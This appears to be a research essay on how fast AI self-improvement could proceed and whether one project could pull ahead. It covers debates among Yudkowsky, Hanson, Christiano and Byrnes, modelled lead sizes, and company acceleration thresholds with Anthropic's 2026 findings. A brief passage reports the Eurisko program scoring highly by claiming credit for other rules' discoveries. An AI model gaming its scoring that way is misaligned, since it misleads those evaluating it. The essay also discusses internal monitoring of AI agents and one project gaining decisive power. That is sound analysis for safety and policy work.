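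The strongest objection is the one about trading content, but distillation weakens it, because a rival that can train on a model's answers doesn't need the model's weights. A more serious limit on the scoring is that it covers years when humans did the research and laboratories published much of it. Hanson won the points about that period, but Yudkowsky's central claim was about what happens after AI systems take over the research. Companies have also become less willing to publish since the period the scoring covers.

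### Start-ups and crowded fields

Paul Christiano has a different argument against one project suddenly pulling ahead, based more on economic incentives than on sharing. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it in a long written conversation that began with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". In the essay, Christiano argues that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. If it's worth spending a given sum on an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worth spending half as much on one that could transform it. Strong AI would therefore already be widespread by the time any project took the lead.

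Yudkowsky thought a project could have nearly all of a technology without having nearly all of its effects. He asked where to find the earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the currency released a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. A nuclear pile that produces 0.999 new neutrons per neutron fizzles, while one that produces 1.001 has a growing chain reaction. His favourite example was that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact.

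Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee argument was that evolution hadn't been trying to produce technology, while AI companies are trying hard to produce useful AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. When the company finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

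Christiano's answer about the start-ups was that it's easier to make a big jump in a field where few people have spent much money. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, leapt ahead when DeepMind put a large team on a problem that others had attacked with far fewer people. Christiano expected AI research to attract so much money before any takeoff that skilled labour would become the main limit, and later in the conversation he spoke of trillions of dollars. A newcomer would then be competing with all that investment. Yudkowsky called this picture "pretty darn prohibited on my model". Spending has since moved a long way towards what Christiano expected, with large technology companies putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI data centres.

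The start-up example was hard to settle because the answer depends on how narrowly one defines a field. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were working on aeroplanes but plenty were working on balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano's view can say that the winner had been alone in a narrow niche, so no example could refute the view. Christiano's side had two replies. First, a fair test would count all start-ups, including the failures, and measure the share of total progress that came from surprise winners, which Christiano thought was very small. Second, a new technology is usually worse than the old one at first, so in a field that people care about, others notice it and start investing before it overtakes the old one.

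That second reply is much stronger for observers inside the project than for those outside it. Christiano acknowledged that a result can seem to come out of nowhere when a large private project has worked on it for a long time without disclosing it, so a takeoff might look gradual to the company's staff and sudden to its rivals. His argument does least to rule out this version of the local scenario, though he put the probability of the sort of abrupt world Yudkowsky imagines at only about 10–20%.

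Christiano expected AI at some point to double the speed of all AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a year. But he doubted that one system would start this process by itself while the others were still at the old pace.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the answer depends on how long a takeoff lasts. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none need ever be far ahead. A takeoff lasting months or a few years could produce either outcome, because the leader in an important technology has usually been a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest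 competitor.

A worked example shows how this plays out. Suppose that the leader's speed-up is 1 today and doubles every six months, so that it is 2 after six months and 4 after a year. A rival follows exactly the same path three months later. The leader's progress by month $T$, in months of work at today's pace, is

$$P(T)=\int_0^T 2^{t/6}\,dt=\frac{6}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/6}-1\right)$$

and the gap between the two is

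$$P(T)-P(T-3)\approx 2.5\times 2^{T/6}$$

Measured in months of progress at today's pace, the gap starts at about 2.5 and grows to 5 after six months and about 10 after a year, even though the rival is never more than three months behind by the calendar. It starts below 3 because the leader was slightly slower in the three months before.

With the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues start from, such a gap makes the leader's software about 1.5 times as good as the rival's at the start and 4.8 times as good after a year. If five projects had equal chips and four of them were three months behind the leader, the leader's better software would after a year let it run more AI researchers than the other four combined. That is a big lead, but not nearly enough to defeat the rest of the world.

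The rival might copy faster. If its lag shrinks from three months to one over the year, the gap at the end is 3.8 months of progress at the old pace, still more than the 2.5 months at the start. To keep the gap from growing while the leader's speed quadruples, the rival would have to cut its lag to about three weeks, which means copying several times faster than is enough today.

Alternatively, the leader might keep its best models internal. Suppose the rival had been relying on the leader's released models and papers, and without them its speed doubles only every nine months. After a year, the gap is 14.5 months of progress at the old pace, and the rival needs more than six months, instead of three, to reach the leader's current level.

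But secrecy can also slow the leader, because a company that doesn't sell its best model earns less and can buy fewer chips. If the leader's doubling time rises from six months to seven, and the rival did not need the leader's releases, the gap after a year is 7.2 months instead of 10.1.

| After one year | Gap, in months of old-pace progress | Leader's software relative to rival's |
|---|---|---|
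| Same path, three months apart | 10.1 | 4.8 times |
| Rival cuts its lag to one month | 3.8 | 1.8 times |
| Leader goes quiet and the rival slows down | 14.5 | 9.4 times |
| Leader goes quiet, loses income, and the rival doesn't slow down | 7.2 | 3.0 times |

These figures are illustrations and depend heavily on speed continuing to double for a year, but they show that Yudkowsky had a much faster takeoff in mind. For a seven-day lead to contain ten years of progress at today's pace, the leader would have to be moving about 520 times as fast as today. Reaching that speed would take about four and a half years on the example's path, and the field would be very different by then. A lead of several months can become important in a fairly ordinary takeoff, but a very short lead matters only if the acceleration is extremely abrupt.

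### Whether computing power holds the leader back

The example assumes that a bigger AI workforce keeps making research faster. But researchers also need chips to run experiments. If the number of chips available for experiments stays fixed, a million extra AI researchers might mostly be waiting to use them.

Economists describe this with a production function. Let $L$ be research labour, $K$ the computing power for experiments, and $R$ the pace of research, with all three set to 1 at the start and the two inputs given equal weight:

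$$R=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho}+\tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ describes how well labour can substitute for computing power. The usual measure, the elasticity of substitution, is $1/(1-\rho)$. When this elasticity is below 1, a shortage of one input puts a limit on output, however much of the other is available.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while $K$ stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5 ($\rho=-1$), research becomes about twice as fast, and adding more labour can never speed it up beyond that. With an elasticity of 0.83 ($\rho=-0.2$), it becomes about 10 times as fast, with a ceiling of 32. With an elasticity of exactly 1, it becomes about 32 times as fast, with no ceiling. So a fairly small difference in the assumed elasticity changes the result from a modest speed-up to a takeoff.

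There may be a low ceiling on how much extra research labour can speed up progress without more computing power, because many results in AI appear only in large training runs and can't be worked out in advance. But better researchers could choose better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop failures early and write code that wastes less computing power. Past data can't easily settle this, because AI companies have expanded their staff and computing power together, and none has yet increased research labour a thousandfold with computing power fixed. Ord's limit on how short each cycle of self-improvement can get would also apply, however many researchers a project has.

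Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect AI labour to be worth more than the human comparison suggests. In 1999, Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of over fifty thousand people in a chess game that lasted four months. Yudkowsky thought the team did badly partly because its members couldn't copy one another's skill or share thoughts directly, whereas copies of an AI could do both. He added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example. The example also concerns only how well many minds work together. Chess players don't have to wait for experiments, so it doesn't show that computing power would stop being a limit.

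A ceiling on the speed of progress limits the lead but doesn't close it. If both projects in the worked example reach a top speed of four times today's pace, the gap settles at 12 months of progress at today's pace, which is the three-month lag multiplied by the top speed. At a top speed of twice today's pace, it settles at 6 months. The gap closes only if progress runs out, for instance because the software approaches the best that the chips can support. The rival then reaches the same level three months later.

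If chips for experiments are the main bottleneck, the project with the most chips will tend to overtake the one with the best ideas. Rivals could also keep up by pooling their chips, if governments and their own lawyers allow it.

### Leaks, secrecy and chips

It is less clear whether data would help one project pull ahead. Hanson's argument that AI grows by accumulating content suggests that a leader can't get far without human knowledge, and today's language models do learn from large amounts of human writing. Much of that writing is public, so this limits all projects about equally. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, as a sign that a good enough system can make its own data. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily generate and score games. The equivalent in research is running experiments, which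 requires chips. A leader's private records of failed experiments might be a more lasting advantage than any public text, because rivals can't see which experiments to avoid.

Keeping a model internal blocks only some of the ways a project's discoveries reach rivals. It prevents distillation, because rivals can't train on answers they can't obtain, and delays imitation, because they don't learn that an approach works. It does much less to stop departing staff from sharing what they know, and nothing to stop a spy from copying the model itself.

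Theft could erase most of a lead in a day. In the worked example, a rival that stole the leader's model after a year would immediately gain about ten months of progress at the old pace. To keep up afterwards, it would need chips and enough understanding of the system to improve it, so a rival with a quarter of the leader's computing power would probably start falling behind again. But a state might have both the spies and the chips. Secrecy therefore protects a leader best against law-abiding companies, and perhaps least against the rivals that worry governments most.

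In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed how long a small project would have to keep a takeoff secret. Hanson observed that if a takeoff lasted two years and others noticed after one, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping something secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. A company with large data centres, many staff and many customers can hide the details of its methods, but it would struggle to hide that it had enough chips for a takeoff, or that it had suddenly stopped releasing models.

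Yudkowsky also argued that a rational leader would have no reason to sell a discovery, even for a billion dollars, if it could reinvest it quickly enough. The argument is convincing if this takes five seconds, but if it takes two years, the company has to pay for chips and electricity in the meantime, and its investors may insist on sales. AI companies now sell access to strong models partly to pay for the next ones. A leader might be able to afford to stop selling access only once its models earned or saved enough internally, or once a government was paying.

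Chips are harder to copy than ideas, and control over them is probably the most durable advantage a leading project could have. Governments can also see this advantage and act on it before a takeoff begins. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. This would make a local takeoff less likely to leave one project in charge. But it might also give more projects enough computing power to take off, which would raise the field's total risk unless the projects' risks overlap almost completely.

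## Could a small or little-known project take off first?

Having more chips protects a leading company's position only if a takeoff needs a lot of them. If a small team found a method that needed very few, it could take off while its larger rivals were still building data centres. The risk would be specific to that team, because nobody else would have the method. Yudkowsky long expected powerful AI to come from a small group, and many researchers now consider that expectation a mistake. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety by studying how the brain learns, defends it in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025).

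### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never reach superintelligence, whatever companies add to them. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, but he does argue that a much more powerful kind of learning algorithm remains to be discovered, because human brains already run one. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with a single brain design, which is simple enough to fit in our genome and has changed little since our split from chimpanzees. Byrnes credits these achievements mainly to the cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and, he thinks, runs one general learning algorithm that nobody yet understands.

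He also expects the algorithm to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, and could even train it from scratch, with a thousand times less computation than language models needed in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, so training the new system would take about $2\times10^{22}$. Byrnes thinks researchers would in practice use about ten chips like Nvidia's H100, and he expects training to take a couple of weeks. At roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second each, ten H100s would take a little over three weeks, which is close to his estimate, and the run would cost something like $13,000 at 2025 prices.

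Byrnes's most unusual premise is that once the new kind of AI can do anything clearly impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in the AI 2027 scenario. Language models got good quickly by imitating human text, but they have less to imitate once they approach what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come before such a system matches people. He thinks any obstacle big enough to stop it short of superintelligence would have stopped it earlier.

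If so, the takeoff would last between zero and two years, and a single training run might cover the whole distance. It wouldn't depend on AI R&D automation, unlike the takeoffs discussed so far. Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the usual story, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AI researchers add optimisation power even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low over the critical range, so a small team's ordinary effort would be enough for takeoff. The team would have little reason to release early versions, because it wouldn't need revenue to buy more chips and its engineers could spend their time improving the system instead.

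Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", counting from mid-2025, and doubts that anyone will build it in under five. So even the main recent defender of the small-team scenario thinks the takeoff, though very fast once it started, probably wouldn't start in the next few years.

### Why large companies might get there first

The most detailed reply comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a worse version of any new method to come first, probably on a very large number of chips. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The companies that own such clusters would then be ahead.

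Greenblatt also argues that the AlphaZero example counts against Byrnes. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and programs that learned from human games played quite well before self-play overtook them. He estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more computing power. A team that had just reached skilled human level with ten chips would need 300 to 3,000 to make that jump, while a company with a hundred thousand chips could provide the extra computing power the same week.

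Byrnes and his critics also disagree about whether half of the algorithm would be useful. One commenter argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain must contain many separate innovations, perhaps twenty, each useful by itself. Researchers would find them one at a time, and each would make AI somewhat better. Another commenter replied that copying a finished machine is different from inventing it. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This is a good reply, but it only helps Byrnes if researchers reach the new algorithm by copying the brain.

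A new method might also combine well with existing ones. Greenblatt thinks companies would mix a brain-like algorithm with large-scale imitation of human text because this would bring useful results sooner, which would make progress look smoother. Byrnes doubts that the mix would help. He compares it to a module in someone's brain that makes her repeat whatever she hears others say in the same situation, which he expects would get in the way of understanding. His claim about takeoff covers only what happens once a system can do impressive things that language models can't.

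A larger company could also overtake the small team. If 30 person-years of work remain when the method first looks promising, ten people need three years. A company that put 300 people on the problem would need about five weeks if the work divided neatly. The work wouldn't divide that neatly, but the company would still probably finish first. So the small team is likely to finish first only if the remaining work is near the bottom of Byrnes's range, or if nobody else notices the method. Large companies do notice promising methods, as they did when OpenAI's o1 showed that a new kind of training worked.

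Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the new algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. That now looks like an underestimate, since AI already completes about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work under only high-level supervision. Byrnes also compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that carried a $1 million prize for years, to show that a long search can fail even when the answer exists. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. Byrnes says he isn't sure he even cares whether language models find the new algorithm, since his concern is what happens afterwards. But their help affects which project finds it first, because the large companies have the strongest models and don't release all of them.

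Greenblatt disagreed. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from unimpressive to superintelligent AI in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He said he might go slightly higher out of deference to people who find it more likely. He also gave a 10% chance that some project, of any kind, would make a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate its own development.

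The 3% is an estimate for a very narrow event with no end date. The chance of a small-project takeoff in the next few years could be lower than 3%, because the period is short, or higher, because many more kinds of takeoff would count. For example, the 3% excludes a team of twenty that takes off over three months on a hundred chips, as well as most of Byrnes's own range of zero to two years.

Greenblatt also treats the enormous investment in AI as evidence against the small-team view, though only by a factor of about two. Such investment is expected if takeoff is gradual, while Byrnes's view gives no reason to expect it or not. This seems about right, since if language models are a separate line of technology that will level off, as Byrnes believes, heavy investment in them is compatible with a surprise from somewhere else.

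### Earlier attempts, and lists of projects

Small teams have long tried to build self-improving AI. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from around 1980, used rules of thumb and could write new ones, including rules for making rules. With Lenat's help, it designed fleets that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. One of its rules earned a high score by putting its own name on other rules' discoveries. The improvements petered out, and Lenat decided that the program lacked ordinary knowledge about the world. In 1984 he began Cyc to supply that knowledge by hand. Cyc was still running in 2020, and its work included terrorism analysis for US defence agencies. OpenCog, an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel, aimed to reach general intelligence by combining several kinds of AI in one system.

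None of these came close to a takeoff, but this is weak evidence about the next few years. If Byrnes is right about the computing power needed, small teams have been able to afford enough of it only recently. A 1984 Cray supercomputer performed fewer than $10^9$ operations per second, so his training run would have taken it over 600,000 years.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every project working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72 in 37 countries. The 2020 survey classifies each project by institution, country, size, stated goals, military links, open-source code and attention to safety. Of the 72 projects, 39 belonged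 at least partly to private companies and 15 to academic institutions. Most were small or medium-sized, with fewer than about 30 full-time staff, and nine had identifiable military connections, mostly through funding for basic research.

On risk, both surveys mainly report how much attention projects gave to safety, which in most cases was little or none. They warn that companies might put profit first, but they see room for cooperation because many projects shared staff or goals and most were in the US or allied countries. They give no probability that any project would succeed. Fitzgerald and colleagues say their method couldn't assess a project's capacity to build AGI, and they offer size as a rough and possibly misleading proxy. Size was a good guide for two of the four largest projects in 2020. OpenAI and DeepMind now lead the field, but Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which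 both set out to simulate brains, never became important AI developers.

The surveys are more useful for estimating how many projects such lists miss. When Fitzgerald and colleagues looked back at 2017 with better search methods, they found that at least 70 projects had been active that year, 25 of which the original list had missed. Searches of the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub accounted for 25 of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list. Six projects from 2017 couldn't have appeared in the first survey because they had no public presence yet, and Fitzgerald and colleagues guess that a similar number were invisible in 2020. That guess is probably too low, since a project that shut down without ever going public would never be counted.

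The inclusion rule matters more than the missing names. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that used only deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, unless the projects' teams said they were trying to build AGI. They did this because so much work used deep learning. The rule would have excluded a group like the one that introduced the transformer, as well as an academic group that found Byrnes's algorithm while studying robots or the brain and didn't think of its work as AGI.

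### Start-ups that aim at self-improvement

Some of today's candidates are easy to find because they advertise self-improvement. Recursive Superintelligence launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Its founders include Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI that improves* (2026) reported that it had fewer than 30 staff and no released product. According to The Decoder, the company wants to automate the whole scientific method, starting with AI research. GV, one of its lead investors, presents this automation in *Recursive Superintelligence* as a complement to training ever larger models, so the company is betting partly on new methods, as a small team in Byrnes's scenario would.

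The company's first public results came with a $410 million, multi-year deal for computing power that Amazon announced in July 2026. Its automated research system set records on three benchmarks, including the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. These are real results in AI research, and on one leaderboard the system beat a record that people had built up over two years. But a speedrun gives a quick, unambiguous score, so it is one of the easier parts of research to automate, and a trick that speeds up training for a small model may not help a large one.

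Socher himself sets a higher bar. In NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, he says that asking one AI to improve another is just improvement. True recursive self-improvement, he says, means automating the entire process of having ideas, carrying them out and checking them. The benchmark records show a system improving small models and other code. To show a self-improvement loop, the company would need to report that these improvements made the research system better at research, and by how much.

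Ricursive Intelligence, a different company with a similar name, applies AI to chip design. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, created Google's chip-layout system, AlphaChip. The company launched in December 2025 and raised $300 million the next month at a $4 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Peddie counted fewer than ten employees at the time. The company wants a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and the chips train better AI. Such a loop is much slower than one in software, so Ricursive's stand-alone risk is probably very low. But if it sold faster chip design to everyone, it could add to the risk at other projects.

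Both start-ups are tiny compared with the leading companies. Recursive's Amazon deal is worth $410 million over several years, a small fraction of what the largest technology companies spend on data centres in one year. If a takeoff comes from a huge AI workforce doing research, as Chan and colleagues describe, Recursive is far less likely to go first than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have stronger models and many more chips to run them on. If Byrnes is right about computing power, however, Recursive would have plenty of chips. Greenblatt estimated that a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, so $410 million would pay for about 2,000 such runs. Hundreds of other companies and universities would also have enough chips, and Recursive would still need the right idea.

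### Projects that nobody can see

A team on Byrnes's path would look unimpressive until shortly before its takeoff, so a lack of results from small teams is only weak evidence that no such team exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that some small team is on this path, and a 90% chance that such a team would go unnoticed for the next year. If a year passes and no such team is noticed, the estimate should fall only to about 1.8%. To raise it from 2% to 20%, the analyst would need evidence about 12 times as likely if such a team exists as if none does.

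A method whose performance rises much faster with computing power than a language model's does, at several scales and when other people run it, would be better evidence than a new record on a familiar benchmark. Ordinary progress produces such records all the time, so they wouldn't meet that standard. Outsiders could check how the method scales while the systems were still small and unimpressive. It would also be striking if an AI acquired a skill that language models get only from human examples. Byrnes mentions the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical sign language without having learned one. His view would be considerably more plausible if a group of AIs did the same, going well beyond the simple codes such groups have already invented in experiments.

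The estimate should also depend on how language models progress. If they stopped improving despite much more computing power, that would support Byrnes's claim that they are the wrong kind of algorithm, while continued progress weakens it. Secrecy is a poor signal because start-ups often hide their work for ordinary commercial reasons.

Most of the small-project risk may come from projects that nobody could name in advance. If a thousand teams each had an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the method and taking off, their combined risk would be about 2%, yet no single team would be worth watching. An estimate for the field should therefore include an entry for unlisted projects. Leaving it out would treat their risk as zero, and dividing it among the known start-ups would overstate the risk from those companies.

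Byrnes thinks this part of the risk would be only marginally easier to control if governments knew where all the large data centres were and what they ran, because tens of thousands of people and groups could train the new kind of AI once the method was known. He considers it hopeless to regulate researchers who test small models and publish the results, and would rather have safety research ready before the method appears. Monitoring data centres would still be useful if, as Greenblatt expects, somebody first gets the new method to work on a very large cluster.

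## What tests do AI companies set for acceleration inside their own projects?

Outsiders can monitor data centres to see which projects have enough chips for a takeoff, but only a company's own staff can see how fast its research is moving. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written and published acceleration thresholds for their own projects, and each decides for itself whether it has crossed them. The thresholds differ enough that the same events could cross one company's threshold and fall well short of another's.

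### Anthropic's doubling test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities overall to improve at double the earlier rate. Automation of research or engineering, as opposed to hiring or extra chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

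The "earlier rate" is hard to determine. Anthropic's test is met only if progress is double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. This keeps the baseline from rising. A company that compared each year only with the one before could speed up by half every year and never record a doubling. But AI now has at least a collaborative role in over 90% of Anthropic's R&D work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, so Anthropic can only estimate its pace without AI.

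Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, as much as in two years at the old pace (9 × 9). AI researchers can improve algorithms, but they can't do much to make chips arrive sooner. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, a gain that would take three years at the old pace. On these figures, AI that speeds up only algorithmic research must triple the pace of that research to double the pace of the company's overall progress.

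In February 2026 Anthropic described its threshold for acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean twice as much work from each researcher, and Anthropic ruled that meaning out in April. Doubling researchers' productivity would fall far short of the threshold.

The substitution test concerns Anthropic's own models and staff, but the acceleration test refers to "the pace of AI progress" in general, so it is less clear whose progress counts. Under a literal reading, a speed-up across the field could put Anthropic over the threshold even if its own research hadn't changed. In practice, both Anthropic and METR have applied the acceleration test to Anthropic's progress, so it works as a test of one project.

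The word "expect" makes the test stricter, because Anthropic can cross the line before anything has doubled. That is sensible for a warning, since the safeguards take months to build. But Anthropic doesn't say how soon the doubling must be expected. A company that expects its progress to double within three months and one that expects it within three years would both qualify, and most people at AI companies probably expect it eventually.

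Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its plans for that level include ambitious security research to resist the world's best-resourced attackers, regular assessments of whether its models have dangerous goals, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and misbehaviour. Some of this work began before the threshold became an issue. Business Today reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One monitoring system blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions, and another passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

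Anthropic recommends more than this for the industry as a whole, saying that a developer at this level should be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders, including its chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't unconditionally promise to meet that standard on its own.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The "Critical" level means fully automated AI R&D, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a new generation of model arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months.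 For example, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would have to take about four weeks.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. On paper, this is the strictest consequence that any of the three companies attaches to acceleration, but it applies only at five times the old pace, compared with twice for Anthropic's.

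*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the Critical level, objects that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman" research scientist would differ from today's systems, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. According to the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, outside bodies tested the model for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. The second objection seems more serious, because a vague definition does less damage if someone without a financial interest interprets it.

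OpenAI has shown with cyber capabilities that it will act before it is sure. It had rated its earlier models only High, but after one set of results it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. If OpenAI applied the same "cannot rule out" standard to self-improvement, it would have to halt considerably earlier, because it could hardly justify waiting for several months of fivefold speed before admitting that full automation was possible.

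The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google doesn't define "substantially" or specify the years it uses for the historical rate. Reaching either level calls for tighter security and a review of the safety case, which can cover large internal deployments as well as public releases. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up, so by its own account it hasn't reached the acceleration level.

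If AI has made a company's progress three times as fast as before, and the new pace has lasted six months, the company has crossed the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Under OpenAI's policy, it is still below Critical unless it also has a superhuman research scientist. Under Google's, someone has to judge whether a threefold speedup is substantial, and would probably decide that it is. If nothing has sped up yet, but a model still in training looks likely to triple the pace once the company starts using it, Anthropic's threshold is already met. Google's acceleration level is not met, because it counts only acceleration that has already happened, and neither is OpenAI's speed test.

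A headline that one company has "crossed its threshold" and another hasn't is therefore weak evidence of which is closer to a takeoff. None of the three thresholds is a probability, and none has an end date.

### Anthropic's threshold through 2026

On February 10, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold at the time, which concerned automating entry-level research work. It added that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. In its February risk report, Anthropic then argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

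METR examined that argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The bigger gap was in Anthropic's reasoning, which concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. METR pointed out that research could speed up a great deal before then.

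METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared after the model's release, including its own tests, and on the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. But Anthropic's method could easily have given the wrong answer for a stronger model.

By August the question was how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered its Mythos 5 model and an unreleased one that it called Model 2. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was writing a large majority of the code it merged and that its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast, so it judged that it had not met the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections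 at several points but did not change its conclusions.

METR reviewed the August report in November, after spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low and put the speed-up at around twofold, but thought that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and had plausibly crossed its threshold already. Both findings can be true because the threshold is an early warning, and a company can cross it while its current models are still fairly safe. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the same evidence with the policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

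In August, Anthropic put its speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR's analysis of the company's private numbers gave a figure of 1.97. METR also said the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. Anthropic had therefore crossed the threshold of 2 if it needed to be confident that its speed hadn't doubled in order to count as below it, but not if crossing required confidence that its speed had doubled.

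Early in November, in an updated filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away. Such a delay matters more as progress speeds up. If a company's speed doubles every six months and its estimate is three months old, a reported speed-up of 1.4 times means the true figure is now about 2.

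On November 10, in a further filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The finding therefore depended on the word "expect", and Anthropic didn't have to say that its August conclusion had been wrong. Anthropic told investors first, perhaps because a company selling shares has strong legal reasons to disclose such a risk.

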